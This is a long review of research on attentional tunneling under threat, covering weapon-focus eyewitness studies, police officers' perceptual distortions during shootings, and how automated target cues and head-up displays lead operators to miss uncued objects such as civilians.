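False alarms would be a serious problem in real use. Suppose that a detector is right 83% of the time whether or not the operator is tunneling, and that the operator is tunneling in 50 out of 1,000 seven-second periods. The detector would correctly flag about 42 of those periods and wrongly flag about 162 of the other 950, so four in five alarms would be false. Operators might soon ignore the alarms. This matters for decision support based on eye tracking, which *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested in a simulated drone system.

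Fear might also make a detector less accurate. Researchers can produce tunneling without fear, and *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) describes one way to do it. A detector trained on people who are absorbed in a task but not afraid would learn to detect a steady gaze. If Kahneman was right that high arousal makes attention jump around, a frightened operator's gaze might be much less steady.

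### Making volunteers feel threatened

Informed consent rules out anything close to combat, but researchers still have several ways to threaten volunteers:

| Method | What the volunteer fears | Similarity to combat | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random electric shocks | Brief pain | Harm may come at any moment | The volunteer usually cannot prevent it |
| Return fire that stings | Brief pain | An opponent attacks, and skill helps | Running and shooting also raise the pulse |
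| Evaluation or public scores | Embarrassment | Operators fear blame for mistakes | No lives or careers are at stake |
| Loud noise | Often nothing | Guns and alarms are loud | Noise can arouse people without frightening them, and drowns out speech |

In return-fire exercises, an opponent shoots paint or soap cartridges that hurt through clothing. This suits police officers and infantry but makes little sense for someone at a console. A closer equivalent for a warship's crew would be a shock whenever a simulated missile hit the ship. Unlike random shocks, this would give volunteers a selfish reason to watch the missile and none to watch for an airliner, much like a real crew under attack.

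Evaluation best matches the threat faced by drone crews, who are physically safe but answerable for their mistakes. Hoepf and colleagues used a mild form of it with six students and recent graduates who tracked suspects using simulated drones. The researchers wrote the top scores on a whiteboard next to the workstation, identifying people only by number. The participants said the competition motivated them, which is not the same as being afraid. None of these methods reproduces the fear that a mistake will kill troops on the ground.

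Researchers also have to check that the threat worked, and heart rate alone is not enough to show this. Competition tends to speed up the heart, whereas waiting for a shock slowed it in de Voogd's experiment, and heat, noise and caffeine also affect it. Hoepf and colleagues point out that changes in heart rate are often much larger in the field than in the laboratory, possibly because mistakes in the laboratory have no dire consequences. Pupil size is no more specific to threat, since pleasant pictures can also widen the pupils.

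An anxiety questionnaire can help distinguish fear from excitement, but the anxiety may fade during the task, as it perhaps did for Stanković's students. In a weapon simulation, researchers should record bodily arousal up to the moment the civilian appears and ask about fear as soon as the trial ends. They should also report results for everyone, including volunteers who did not feel afraid. Excluding those people from the threatened group would make it more anxious by temperament than the calm group, and trait anxiety itself affects attention.

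## What witnesses to armed crimes fail to remember

The weapon focus effect is poorer memory for a person's appearance when that person was carrying a weapon. If a gun can draw a witness's attention away from a face, a missile symbol might draw an operator's attention away from an airliner. But most of the evidence comes from staged crimes rather than from robbery victims, who face real danger, and several recent experiments have failed to find the effect.

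### A gun or a cheque

The idea of weapon focus came from experiments by Johnson in the 1970s, which Körner (2024) describes in the dissertation *Die Rolle von Aufmerksamkeit im Kontext des Waffenfokus-Effekts*. Some volunteers waiting in a reception area heard a quarrel with breaking bottles, then saw someone come out of the next room with a bloody letter opener. Others saw someone come out with a pen. Almost everyone who saw the letter opener remembered it, while few could name the pen. At least among the women, those who saw the letter opener remembered the person less well, but the noise or the blood could have affected their memory as much as the weapon did.

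In *Some Facts About 'Weapon Focus'*, Loftus, Loftus and Messo (1987) showed 36 students slides of a man at the counter of a fast-food restaurant. Half the students saw him point a gun at the cashier, and the other half saw him hand her a cheque. The two versions were otherwise the same, and in both she gave him money. There were 18 slides, each shown for 1.5 seconds, and the gun or cheque appeared in four of them, for six seconds in total (Dixon, *Key Studies*, 2019). An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. They then answered questions about the scene and tried to pick the man out of 12 photographs. A second experiment repeated the memory tests with 80 students.

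| Measure | Cheque | Gun |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of looks at the object | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Picked the right man, first experiment | 39% | 11% |
| Picked the right man, second experiment | 35% | 15% |

The 11% in the first experiment was only 2 students out of 18, compared with 7 out of 18 for the cheque, and Körner notes that this difference was not statistically significant. The difference in the second experiment was significant, but nobody tracked those students' eyes. The evidence about gaze and the reliable evidence about memory therefore come from different people. Loftus and colleagues also did not report how long the students looked at the man, so they did not show that the extra looks at the gun reduced the time they spent looking at him.

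### How large the effect is

Steblay published the first meta-analysis in 1992, combining 19 tests with 2,082 participants. Weapons moderately reduced the accuracy of descriptions, with an effect size of 0.55, but the effect on line-up identification was only 0.13. That is roughly the difference between 50% of witnesses identifying an unarmed man and 44% identifying an armed one. The second restaurant experiment found a gap about three times as wide as this six-point difference.

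In *Of guns and geese*, Fawcett, Russell and colleagues (2013) found that people who saw an armed person scored an average of 0.53 standard deviations lower on memory tests than people who saw an unarmed one. If memory scores follow a bell curve, about 70% of those who saw an unarmed person would do better than the average witness to an armed one. The size of the effect depended on how long witnesses saw the scene, how soon they took the test and how threatening the event was. It did not differ reliably between laboratory experiments, simulations and real crimes.

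*The impact of weapons and unusual objects*, by Erickson, Brown and colleagues, cites surveys of real cases in which a weapon mattered less than the perpetrator's race or how long the witness had to look. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because real crimes are not randomly assigned to involve a weapon. Armed robberies may be shorter or darker than unarmed ones, and the police cannot always be sure that the person a witness picked was guilty.

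Kocab and Sporer's 2016 meta-analysis also found that weapons impaired descriptions more than identifications. Part of this gap may arise because a questionnaire collects many answers from each witness and a line-up collects only one, which makes a small impairment harder to detect with a line-up. Kocab and Sporer had expected guns to have a larger effect than other weapons but found the opposite. They suggested that knives might frighten people more because the injuries are more gruesome.

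### Threat or surprise

Loftus and colleagues proposed two explanations. A weapon may frighten witnesses, and the arousal may narrow their attention to it, as Easterbrook's theory implies. Or the weapon may attract attention because it is out of place. In an earlier experiment, people viewing a drawing of a farm looked at an octopus sooner and for longer than they looked at a tractor.

Pickel's experiments are the main support for the second explanation. *The Weapon Focus Effect* (Carlson, Pleasant and colleagues, 2016) describes one in which a raw chicken in a hair salon impaired memory much as a weapon would. In others, a handgun impaired memory at a sporting event but not at a shooting range, and when a priest carried it but not when a police officer did. In 2009 Pickel found that a knife impaired memory more than a knitting needle when a woman held it, and that the needle impaired it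 more when a man held it.

Direct tests of threat have given mixed results, as Körner recounts. In 1987 Tooley and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of men while playing unpleasant noise and threatening them with electric shocks. The volunteers were worse at identifying men who held weapons, but the noise and the threat of shock made no difference. Maass and Köhnken found that people remembered a person with a syringe less well whether or not they expected an injection. Brunyé and Mahoney found that raising arousal through exercise improved memory for the weapons but did not worsen memory for the surroundings.

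In a 2014 virtual reality study, Kim and colleagues varied threat and unusualness separately and found that each impaired memory independently of the other. Their participants may have felt more threatened than people watching slides. Fawcett's finding that threat increases the weapon focus effect also suggests that surprise does not fully explain it.

Carlson's group tried to separate the two by filming a man who did one of four things to the viewer. They analysed results from 850 students, who then saw a six-person line-up containing either the man or an innocent suspect who resembled him.

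| What the man did | Picked him when he was in the line-up | Picked the innocent suspect when he was not |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over a stapler | 63% | 17% |
| Struck with the stapler | 68% | 16% |
| Handed over a stuffed toy | 66% | 11% |
| Pointed a handgun | 65% | 26% |

Neither explanation predicts this pattern. A man who attacks with a stapler is threatening and a man who hands over a stuffed toy is odd, but neither video made students less accurate. Only the gun increased false identifications, and the increase was clearly significant only in comparison with the toy. The gun did not affect how many students recognised the right man. Students who were highly confident tended to be right whichever video they had seen.

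### Where viewers of a robbery look

Both explanations assume that people look at the weapon instead of the person. *Revisiting the role of attention in the "weapon focus effect"* (Körner, Faul and Nuthmann, 2023) tested this with 68 people in Germany, who watched a silent video of a robber holding a gun or a phone. Viewers did not look at the gun significantly longer than at the phone, and they looked at the robber for about as long in either case. When the researchers turned the video into a slide show, viewers looked more at the gun than at the phone, as in the 1987 study, but they still did not look less at the robber. The gun did not impair memory in either format.

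The group's next study, *Is a knife the same as a plunger?* (2024), used conditions that should have made the effect as strong as possible. A woman robbed a man while holding a knife, a water bottle or a plunger, and she was in view for about 12 seconds. The 162 viewers spent about half of that time looking at her and only 11–12%, or about 1.4 seconds, looking at the object, whichever it was. Their answers about her appearance were 78% correct when she held the knife or the plunger and 77% correct when she held the bottle.

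The knife did make them look less at her face and more at her body, perhaps to see whether her arm was about to move. About 1.5 and 2.5 seconds after she came in, as she pressed the victim to hand over the money, the knife and the plunger each briefly drew about twice as much gaze as the bottle. So an alarming object may take attention from its surroundings for a fraction of a second without holding it.

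In an online experiment with the same videos and 228 people, the knife and the plunger both impaired memory when the video had sound, but not when it was silent. The laboratory version had also included sound, and the researchers could not explain why its results differed. People who saw the knife rated their own arousal at less than 2 out of 5, so even this effect is weak evidence about how strong fear affects memory.

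*Four (and a half) preregistered failures to replicate the weapon focus effect* (2026) reports five online experiments, with 1,316 people in total, that used materials from studies that had found the effect. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. None of the experiments found that a weapon significantly impaired description or identification, and in some of them people remembered the armed person better. Given these results, Fawcett, Peace and Greve now look too confident in their 2016 judgment, in *Looking down the barrel of a gun*, that weapon focus was robust enough to guide legal practice if courts considered what the witness expected to see.

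People watching at home may feel little threat, so these failures to find an effect do not rule one out in real robberies. But operators also work from screens, and the failures weaken the case that seeing a weapon on a screen is enough to produce the effect.

### Stress and eyewitness memory

A witness may be under severe stress with no weapon in sight. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) combined 27 tests of identification, with 1,727 participants, and 36 tests of recall, with 1,946. High stress impaired both, with an effect size of 0.31 for each. The review included only published experiments, which may exaggerate the average effect because null results are harder to publish.

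Most contentiously, they left out a group of experiments in which upsetting pictures had improved memory for central details. They argued that these pictures had made people interested, not afraid. Interest produces an orienting response, in which the heart slows and attention goes to the most informative part of the scene, while threat produces a defensive response, in which the heart speeds up and the body prepares to act. Viewers of gruesome slides had normal resting heart rates, and in several experiments their hearts slowed. However, de Voogd's experiment showed that a slowing heart does not rule out fear.

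Deffenbacher and colleagues also favoured a model in which a very worried person performs better as bodily arousal rises, up to a point, and then abruptly gets much worse. They rejected the smooth inverted U of the Yerkes-Dodson law, in which performance declines gradually after its peak. Data from two eyewitness studies fit the abrupt pattern. If it applies to weapon crews, a crew that copes well in a tense exercise could still fail suddenly in combat, and laboratory experiments with mild threats would not reveal this risk.

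*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* (Wulff and Thomas, 2021) notes that eyewitness researchers tend to believe stress impairs witnesses' memory, while researchers who study memory in general often think that stress during an event can strengthen memory for it. Some newer eyewitness experiments, which used well-validated methods of inducing stress, found no impairment.

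### What counts as a central detail

A common summary of this research is that frightened people remember central details and forget peripheral ones. Some expert witnesses in sexual assault trials go further and tell juries that the central details are accurate. Davis, Hogan and Hart dispute this in *Myths of trauma memory*. They accept that emotion narrows attention but argue that it is hard to predict what people will focus on. Survivors of assaults have reported remembering the wallpaper, the upholstery of a car or the smell of cologne. Disgust or shame can also turn attention away from whatever caused it.

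"Central" has no fixed meaning in these studies. Weapon focus researchers usually call the gun central and the robber's face peripheral, although the face is what the police most need and may be less than a metre from the gun. If researchers decide afterwards that whatever people remembered was central, no result could count against the rule that people remember central details. To test the rule, they must decide beforehand which details are central and whether they mean central in space, to the witness's priorities or to the investigation.

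People can also misremember what they watched closely. According to Davis and colleagues, people mostly store the gist of how they interpreted an event, and the exact images fade. An operator who watches a man closely and mistakes his shovel for a rifle may later remember a rifle. An inquiry that treats a frightened operator's clearest memories as the most reliable could therefore repeat the operator's mistake.

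### From witnesses to operators

A dangerous or odd object can take attention from what is around it, at least briefly. This is the finding that transfers best to a weapon display, but how strongly it applies depends on why weapons attract attention. If they do so because they are unusual, they should have little effect on operators, who expect to see them, just as a gun at a shooting range had no effect in Pickel's study. If they do so because they are threatening, an incoming missile could still distract a crew that has trained for one.

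A witness who cannot describe a robber's face still knows that there was a robber. This is also a milder failure than that of a weapon system operator who does not notice a civilian on the display at all.

Becklen and Cervone tested whether people who fail to report something have merely forgotten it. Viewers followed a filmed ball game during which a woman with an umbrella walked through. When the film stopped while she was still on screen, 7% reported her, compared with 34% when it continued until she had walked off. If people were noticing her and quickly forgetting, asking sooner should have raised the figure.

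Unlike bystanders, who have little to do except watch, operators have a job to do. Erickson and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people played an action thriller game while others only watched it. Both groups later constructed a picture of a face that had appeared briefly. Other people named the face from the players' pictures only half as often as from the watchers'. The players may have done worse because they were more anxious, or just because they were busier.

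Two experiments that Wulff and Thomas review are closer to an operator's work. In one, military personnel monitored security camera footage in which a woman put down a suspicious package, looked into the camera and left. Of the personnel, 61% missed her, and 76% missed a woman dressed as a pirate, so even a very odd sight may not attract a busy person's attention. In the other, police took part in a simulated traffic stop with a gun in plain view on the dashboard, and 33% of experienced officers and 58% of trainees missed it. Participants in both experiments were looking for danger as part of their job, and many missed it even though they were under no serious threat. As of 2021, Wulff and Thomas knew of no experiment that had directly tested whether acute stress makes such misses more common.

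## What police officers and soldiers report after shootings

Police officers who have shot someone were doing a job under real danger, which most witness experiments lack. *Police Responses to Officer-Involved Shootings* (Klinger, 2001) describes interviews with 80 American officers about 113 incidents in which they had shot people. Officers reported that sounds seemed quieter than normal in 82% of the incidents and that some seemed exceptionally loud in 20%. They reported tunnel vision in 51% and seeing something in unusual detail in 56%. *Police Officers' Perceptual Distortions During Lethal Force Situations* (Klinger and Brunson, 2009) presents the same figures to inform US courts, which judge an officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene.

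Klinger had officers tick the distortions they remembered from before they fired, and then those from while they were firing or just afterwards.

| Distortion | Before firing | While firing or just after | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | 41% | 38% | 51% |
| Heightened visual detail | 47% | 45% | 56% |
| Diminished sound | 42% | 78% | 82% |
| Intensified sound | 10% | 13% | 20% |

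The overall figures for vision were steady, but many officers' vision changed during the incident. Tunnel vision had ended by the time the officer fired in 15 of the 46 incidents that began with it, and it started only at that point in 12 other incidents. Officers had both tunnel vision and heightened visual detail before firing in only 10% of incidents, compared with about 19% expected if the two were unrelated. Some officers apparently saw unusual detail without losing sight of their surroundings, or at least without noticing the loss.

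Hearing changed the most. In 38 of the 55 incidents in which it had been normal beforehand, some sounds became fainter when the officer fired. Most officers who reported fainter sounds were describing their own gunshots, which many compared to a cap gun or pop gun. Klinger wondered whether hearing had faded earlier and officers noticed only when they fired, because they know from training how loud a gunshot should be. Similarly, some officers learned that they had misjudged distances only when they saw photographs or measurements of the scene.

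Officers may therefore miss more than they report. They can tell that they didn't hear a gunshot because they know how one normally sounds. An operator who overlooks a civilian on the display has no similar cue, and may never find out unless someone replays the recording.

Officers who had feared for themselves before firing reported more distortions at that stage, but the correlation was weak (0.22), so fear accounted for only about 5% of the variation in distortions between incidents. One officer who needed more than sixty stitches after a suspect slashed him with a knife said he had felt no fear. Klinger's yes-or-no questions may have hidden a stronger link, and officers may be poor judges of how frightened they were. But intense concentration could produce some of the same distortions, so the interviews don't establish that fear caused them.

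### Why the surveys disagree

The largest later survey, Artwohl's *Perceptual and Memory Distortion During Officer-Involved Shootings* (2002), collected written answers from 157 officers between 1994 and 1999. Klinger compares his own results with four earlier surveys, by Nielsen, by Solomon and Horn, by Campbell (who studied FBI agents), and by Artwohl and Christensen. Artwohl adds another survey, from 1998.

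| Survey | Officers | Tunnel vision | Heightened detail | Diminished sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen, 1981 | 63 | 43% | Not asked | 27% |
| Solomon and Horn, 1986 | 86 | 37% | 18% | 51% |
| Campbell, 1992 | 167 | 44% | Not asked | 42% |
| Artwohl and Christensen, 1997 | 72 | 82% | 65% | 88% |
| 1998 survey | 348 | 45% | 41% | 51% |
| Klinger, 2001 | 80 | 51% | 56% | 82% |
| Artwohl, 2002 | 157 | 79% | 71% | 84% |

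The share of people who reported tunnel vision ranges from 37% to 82% across surveys. In the two largest surveys of police officers from the last decade covered, the rates were 45% and 79%. Chance cannot explain that gap, because samples of that size have margins of error of only about 5 or 6 percentage points. The two highest figures both come from Artwohl's work, and the 72 officers in the 1997 book may be among the 157 in the later article.

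Timing probably explains part of the gap. The 1998 researchers questioned officers three to five days after the shooting, just before a debriefing. Artwohl told most of hers to wait until after a group debriefing, usually two to four weeks after the shooting, because she had noticed that many officers did not realise how much they had missed until they heard what others had seen. Her figure for memory loss was also much higher, 52% against 22%. Hearing colleagues' accounts may have helped officers recognise real gaps in their memory, or taught them which distortions to expect. Delay alone does not produce high figures, since nearly all of Klinger's interviews took place at least a year after the shooting, and one 25 years after.

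The reported rates also depend on how the questions are asked. Klinger's form had a checkbox labeled "tunnel vision" with no definition. One officer might tick it because the edges of the scene seemed to go dark, and another because he had thought only about the suspect's gun. Klinger also asked about two moments in each incident, which raised the total. He reported tunnel vision in 51% of incidents, but the figure would have been 38% if he had asked only about the time of firing.

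None of these samples was random. Klinger started with officers he knew and asked them to recommend others, because he expected strangers to refuse or to hide things from him. As a result, a third of the shootings he studied happened during operations by special weapons teams. The surveys are good evidence that these experiences are common and vary widely, but none of their percentages is a reliable estimate for police in general, let alone for people at a console.

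### Gunshots that officers don't hear

Police trainers use the term auditory exclusion for failing to hear, or to remember hearing, loud sounds during an intense event. Small muscles in the middle ear tighten in response to loud noise and dampen it, which is one possible explanation, but they react too slowly to soften a first shot. They also tighten on the practice range, where officers remember their shots as loud.

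Artwohl favours an explanation based on attention. In a book extract in Blue Line, a Canadian police magazine, she says that the brain receives the sound but filters it out while concentrating on the threat. There is some evidence for such a filter. *The role of brain-localized gamma and alpha oscillations in inattentional deafness* reports a brain-imaging study in which a region at the front of the brain became active when people missed sounds, and appeared to suppress the regions that process hearing.

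Inattentional deafness means failing to notice an audible sound because attention is on something else. *The unnoticed zoo* summarises an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which people judged a visual display while a single unexpected tone sounded. With an easy display, 21 of 28 people reported the tone, and with a hard one only 7 did. However, the experimenters asked about the tone afterwards, so people might have heard it and forgotten.

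In *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, Raveh and Lavie (2014) tested whether people doing a hard visual task fail to detect sounds or detect them and then forget. Participants looked for an X or an N in a ring of six letters that appeared for a tenth of a second. The other letters were either small Os, which made the search easy, or letters similar in shape to the targets, which made it hard. A faint tone sounded in 17% of trials. When participants reported the tone after the search, they detected 82% of tones during easy searches and 45% during hard ones. In a second experiment, they pressed a key as soon as they heard the tone, before answering the search question, and the figures were 81% and 51%. This left hardly any time to forget the tone, so the hard search must have made it harder to detect.

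The effect is sometimes smaller. Molloy and colleagues (2015) recorded brain activity during a similar task and found a weaker response to the tones when the visual task was hard. In Medical Xpress (2015), co-author Maria Chait said that people were "not actually hearing" the sounds. But Simons (2015), in *Visual effort and inattentional deafness*, pointed out that detection fell only from 92% to 88%. He also objected to the term "inattentional deafness", because the participants expected the tones and were listening for them.

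The larger difficulty is that a gunshot is more than 100 decibels louder than Raveh and Lavie's tone, which was 28 decibels, quieter than a whisper. According to the university's announcement of the 2015 study, in Neuroscience News' *Focusing on Visual Tasks Makes Us Deaf to Our Surroundings*, sirens and horns are loud enough to be heard despite visual load. If so, visual load alone cannot explain why an officer fails to hear his own gun. One officer in Klinger's study heard the "clack-clack" of his submachine gun's mechanism but not the shots. Neither a general loss of hearing nor a simple shift of attention from sound to sight would explain that.

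The laboratory work is more relevant to operators than to police officers, because an operator's warnings are tones and voices in a headset. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, had 20 people guide one or two aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task. The display also contained 7 or 21 other aircraft, and participants had to report occasional odd tones. They missed more tones when they had a second aircraft to guide, but not when the display was more crowded. A weapon supervisor following two engagements may likewise miss an audible alarm even if the screen is uncluttered. Nobody threatened the participants in these experiments, so the results show what people can miss when they are busy but not afraid.

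### Unheard or forgotten

Researchers can't ask officers in a gunfight to press a key when they hear a sound, as they can with volunteers in an experiment, so they have to rely on what officers remember afterwards. Officers can forget things that certainly happened. In Artwohl's survey, 46% of officers could not remember some of their own behaviour. One had phoned his wife during the pursuit before the shooting and had no memory of the call. An officer who doesn't remember a shot may likewise have heard it and forgotten it.

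Klinger could check officers' memory of how many rounds they had fired against physical evidence, because investigators had counted the rounds. In 37 of the 113 incidents, officers could not give the exact number, and when they were wrong they usually guessed too low.

| Rounds fired | Incidents | Officer knew the exact number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 88 | 81% |
| 6–9 | 17 | 29% |
| 13 or more | 8 | 0% |

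Even officers' correct counts of the rounds they fired overstate what they were aware of at the time. One officer knew he had fired four rounds only because his shotgun held four and was empty. Another, shot by a suspect at close range, did not know he had fired at all until investigators told him.

People can also be sincerely wrong about what they perceived. Among Artwohl's officers, 62% remembered the event in slow motion. Blue Line describes how the neuroscientist David Eagleman tested whether fear slows perception. He dropped volunteers into a net from a 150-foot (46 m) tower while they tried to read a number that flashed too quickly to see normally. They could not read it, which suggests that events seem slow only in memory. Nobody has tested officers' tunnel vision this way, but some of it may also arise afterwards, because people who remember only the gun may conclude that they saw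 only the gun.

Video can correct some of these mistakes. One member of a special weapons team told Artwohl that a tape had convinced him he had seen things that never happened, but that his own version still felt more real. However, Police1 points out that a camera on an officer's chest does not record where the officer looks. Eye-tracking glasses can record this in training. In one exercise, a staged car crash that turned violent, researchers fitted 56 officers with these glasses, heart-rate monitors and body cameras.

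Equally detailed surveys of soldiers about these distortions are much harder to find, and individual accounts such as Ramos's rarely mention what the soldier failed to see or hear. Measurements from combat training help a little. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2021) found that trainees in a close-combat exercise were less aware of their situation while under direct fire, and that this loss was related to higher bodily stress. This is better evidence of a link with arousal than Klinger's interviews, although the trainees were also moving and fighting.

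An inquiry into a weapon strike may also have to decide whether an operator never heard an alarm or heard it and forgot. If an operator says that no alarm sounded, but the system's log shows that they silenced one by hand, they probably heard it and later forgot. If the log shows an alarm but no response, investigators can't tell from the log whether the operator heard it. Klinger advised police investigators to treat an officer's account as a starting point and compare it with the physical evidence, without assuming that a gap or an error is a lie.

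### The claim that stress removes 70% of vision

Police trainers and popular writers often claim that stress can remove 70% of a person's visual field. Blue Line's extract attributes this to "studies" without naming any, and adds that officers compare it to looking through a toilet paper tube. Some versions add a physical cause, such as narrowed blood vessels at the edge of the retina. Aldred's *Seeing and surviving*, an interview with a retired police trainer from Winnipeg, presents this kind of explanation as a theory. An expert witness's handout on JurisPro, a directory of such witnesses, warns that stress may remove all peripheral vision.

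The handout's author relies on Bruce Siddle and David Grossman, two influential writers on combat stress. None of these accounts identifies an experiment that mapped a frightened person's visual field, so the 70% figure has no traceable measurement behind it. A related claim of Siddle's, that performance deteriorates above certain heart rates, at least has named studies. Rejoining the Tao's *Quit Playing Games with My Heart* (2017), a blog post that quotes his book, traces it to experiments from 1971 and 1972 in which exercise, not fear, raised the pulse. Such claims can matter in court, where psychologists disagree about using the biology of stress to defend officers. Some of them accept the biology but think its connection to deadly force is far less clear, according to Washington State University's *Is the Psychology of Deadly Force Ready for the Courts?*

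Experiments give little support to the idea that people literally lose vision under threat. Cornsweet's participants used lights 90° from their gaze while expecting shocks, and *Cognitive tunneling* treats "tunnel vision" under stress as a narrowing of attention, not of sight. The threats in experiments were much milder than a gunfight, so the results cannot rule out some loss of vision in extreme fear.

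Even if the 70% figure were correct, it would not explain a missed civilian. Losing 70% of the normal width of roughly 180° would leave 54°, or 27° on each side of the gaze, and the edge of the 60 cm screen in the earlier example is only 23° from its centre. An operator looking at the centre of the screen would lose sight of the next console but could still see a person at the edge of the video. If the 70% refers to area, about 49° would remain on each side. The toilet paper tube implies a far greater loss. A tube 10 cm long and 4 cm wide leaves about 11° on each side, enough to see the middle 28 cm of the screen.

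## How automated target cues and overlays hide uncued objects

Automated cueing marks a location or object as a likely target, for instance with an arrow or a box around a vehicle. It helps people find what the system has marked, but it can make them worse at noticing everything else. Even a calm operator with a full field of view can miss a civilian if the display has marked something else. Researchers have produced this form of attentional tunneling in people who were not under threat.

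### How a cue shortens a search

When objects look alike, people have to check them more or less one at a time. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard model in which the average time to find a target is

ST = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to inspect and reject one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because, on average, people reach the target after checking half of the other objects. With a perfect cue, they go straight to the target, so the time falls to a + T.

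The year before, in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had tested 24 people who wore a headset that overlays graphics on the real world and searched for one of 32 toy-block models placed around a room. From the results, the researchers estimated *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.29 seconds. With those values, the model predicts a search time of about 9.1 seconds without a cue and 4.9 with one. The measured averages were 10.2 seconds without a cue and 4.9 with an arrow pointing at the target. The arrow also cut errors from 19% to 7%.

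The model also implies that a cue makes operators less likely to notice other objects. Someone who checks objects in random order and stops at the target has an even chance of looking at any given other object first. An unaided operator searching for a vehicle would therefore come across a particular bystander about half the time. With a perfect cue, the operator goes straight to the vehicle and loses nearly all of these accidental discoveries. The operator will then notice the bystander only by continuing to look after finding the vehicle.

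### Tanks, soldiers and a nuclear device

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, measured this effect with eight Army personnel and eight civilians from the University of Illinois. Participants sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls, wearing glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. In each trial they searched for a tank, a soldier or a land mine. When they found a tank or soldier, they reported whether it was friendly or hostile based on the way it faced. They also gave each target's compass bearing. While searching, they had to watch a bar on the display and press a button whenever it grew past a marker.

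The display always cued tanks, never cued soldiers, and cued half of the mines. The cue, which was never wrong, was an arrow that pointed towards the target and turned into a reticle (an aiming mark) once the target was in view.

In one trial in ten, a nuclear device appeared within 15° of a tank or soldier. The display never cued it, but it stood out from the terrain more than the other targets did. The researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

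Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. The nuclear device was conspicuous and important, but they found it in only 53% of trials when it was near a cued tank, compared with 72% when it was near an uncued soldier. Neither Easterbrook's theory nor arousal-biased competition predicts so many misses by calm people.

Since every tank had a cue and no soldier did, some of the difference could be due to the tanks themselves, which may have drawn attention away from the device even without an arrow. The mines are a fairer test of the cue's benefit, because they appeared both with and without one. Participants found cued mines much faster, but they found almost all the mines either way.

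It is also unclear whether the cue narrowed attention or only shortened the search. Each trial ended once the participant reported one object, so finding the tank quickly left less time to notice the device. When participants found the device near a cued tank, they found it slightly sooner than they usually found the tank. Apparently, they either saw it before they reached the tank or missed it. An operator who approves a strike as soon as they have verified the marked target would similarly have less time to notice other objects. If early stopping is the main problem, requiring operators to look over the whole frame before they can approve a strike may help more than changing the mark.

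The researchers also compared a reticle drawn over the target with one that stayed at a fixed place on the display and showed only that the target was somewhere in view. Participants found the device more often with the reticle over the target when the device was near a soldier, but the difference was not reliable when the device was near a tank. However, the reticle over the target made participants less accurate at telling friend from foe and slowed the Army personnel by 0.6 seconds. Yeh and colleagues had warned that a reticle in this position could cover the features needed to identify the target. A box drawn tightly around a vehicle might likewise hide a red cross on its side.

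One trial in ten is far more often than most operators would see a civilian walk into a strike, and participants knew that the device might appear. Both facts suggest that 53% is optimistic for a truly unexpected event.

### Cues that are sometimes wrong

Real target recognition systems make mistakes, and people who know this might look around more. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) tested this idea with 16 military personnel who searched for camouflaged targets in terrain. Half steered through the scene and half watched someone else's route. The cues were right either 100% or 75% of the time.

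Cues again helped participants find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. When the cues were right only 75% of the time, participants more often found an unexpected target next to a cued object. The journal account, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), adds that these less reliable cues also helped less with expected targets. This pattern is expected if both the benefit and the tunneling come from following the cue.

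That account also reports that participants relied more on reliable cues when the terrain looked more realistic. Sharper video could therefore worsen tunneling, though the 2000 paper found no direct effect of realism on trust.

This result implies that tunneling may get worse as target recognition improves, although making a targeting system wrong a quarter of the time would not be a practical way to keep its operators alert. Better recognition also does not by itself help operators notice a civilian the system has not marked. In the nuclear device experiment, every cue was correct, but participants still missed the device nearly half the time when it was near a cued tank.

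People do not become sceptical enough when cues are unreliable. In a 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues had 56 people search among 48 objects in a room. For one group, the cue was wrong in 17% of trials. An arrow pointing at the object and a small map with the object highlighted were both more useful than a picture of the target. But the most effective cue was also the one people most often followed blindly when it was wrong.

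They describe a similar result from an earlier experiment with soldiers, in which cues were 85% reliable. Compared with a hand-held display, an arrow in a helmet display helped more when it was right and did more harm when it pointed at something that was not a target. When a mark seems to be part of the scene, people can use it easily and so tend to trust it.

### Pilots and the blocked runway

A display can also draw attention away from the scene without marking any target. A head-up display projects flight information onto glass in front of the pilot, over the view outside, so the pilot can read it without looking down. *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology* (Foyle, Dowell and Hooey, 2001) describes a 1980 experiment by Fischer, Haines and Price. After pilots had made many simulated landings with a head-up display, another aircraft unexpectedly moved onto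 the runway. Some pilots kept landing as if the runway were clear, although the aircraft was directly behind the symbols they were reading.

*Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (Wickens and Ververs, 1998) mentions a similar case outside the simulator, in which a military pilot failed to see a barrier on a runway. The accident report listed the head-up display as a contributing factor because it was too bright and had too many symbols.

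Whether a head-up display helps or hinders pilots depends largely on what they expect. In their more realistic experiment, Wickens and Ververs found that pilots detected other aircraft better with a head-up display than with instruments lower down. These pilots knew that aircraft would appear and had to press a button when they saw one. But in an experiment by Wickens and Long, a head-up display slowed pilots' reactions to a jet that taxied onto the runway without warning. Symbols on the video may therefore help an operator who has been told to look for civilians but hinder one who does not expect any.

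Cluttering the display with extra information also made pilots worse at detecting both aircraft and changes in their flight instructions, wherever the display was. Dimming the extra symbols reduced the harm to aircraft detection, so a weapon display could dim whatever the operator does not currently need.

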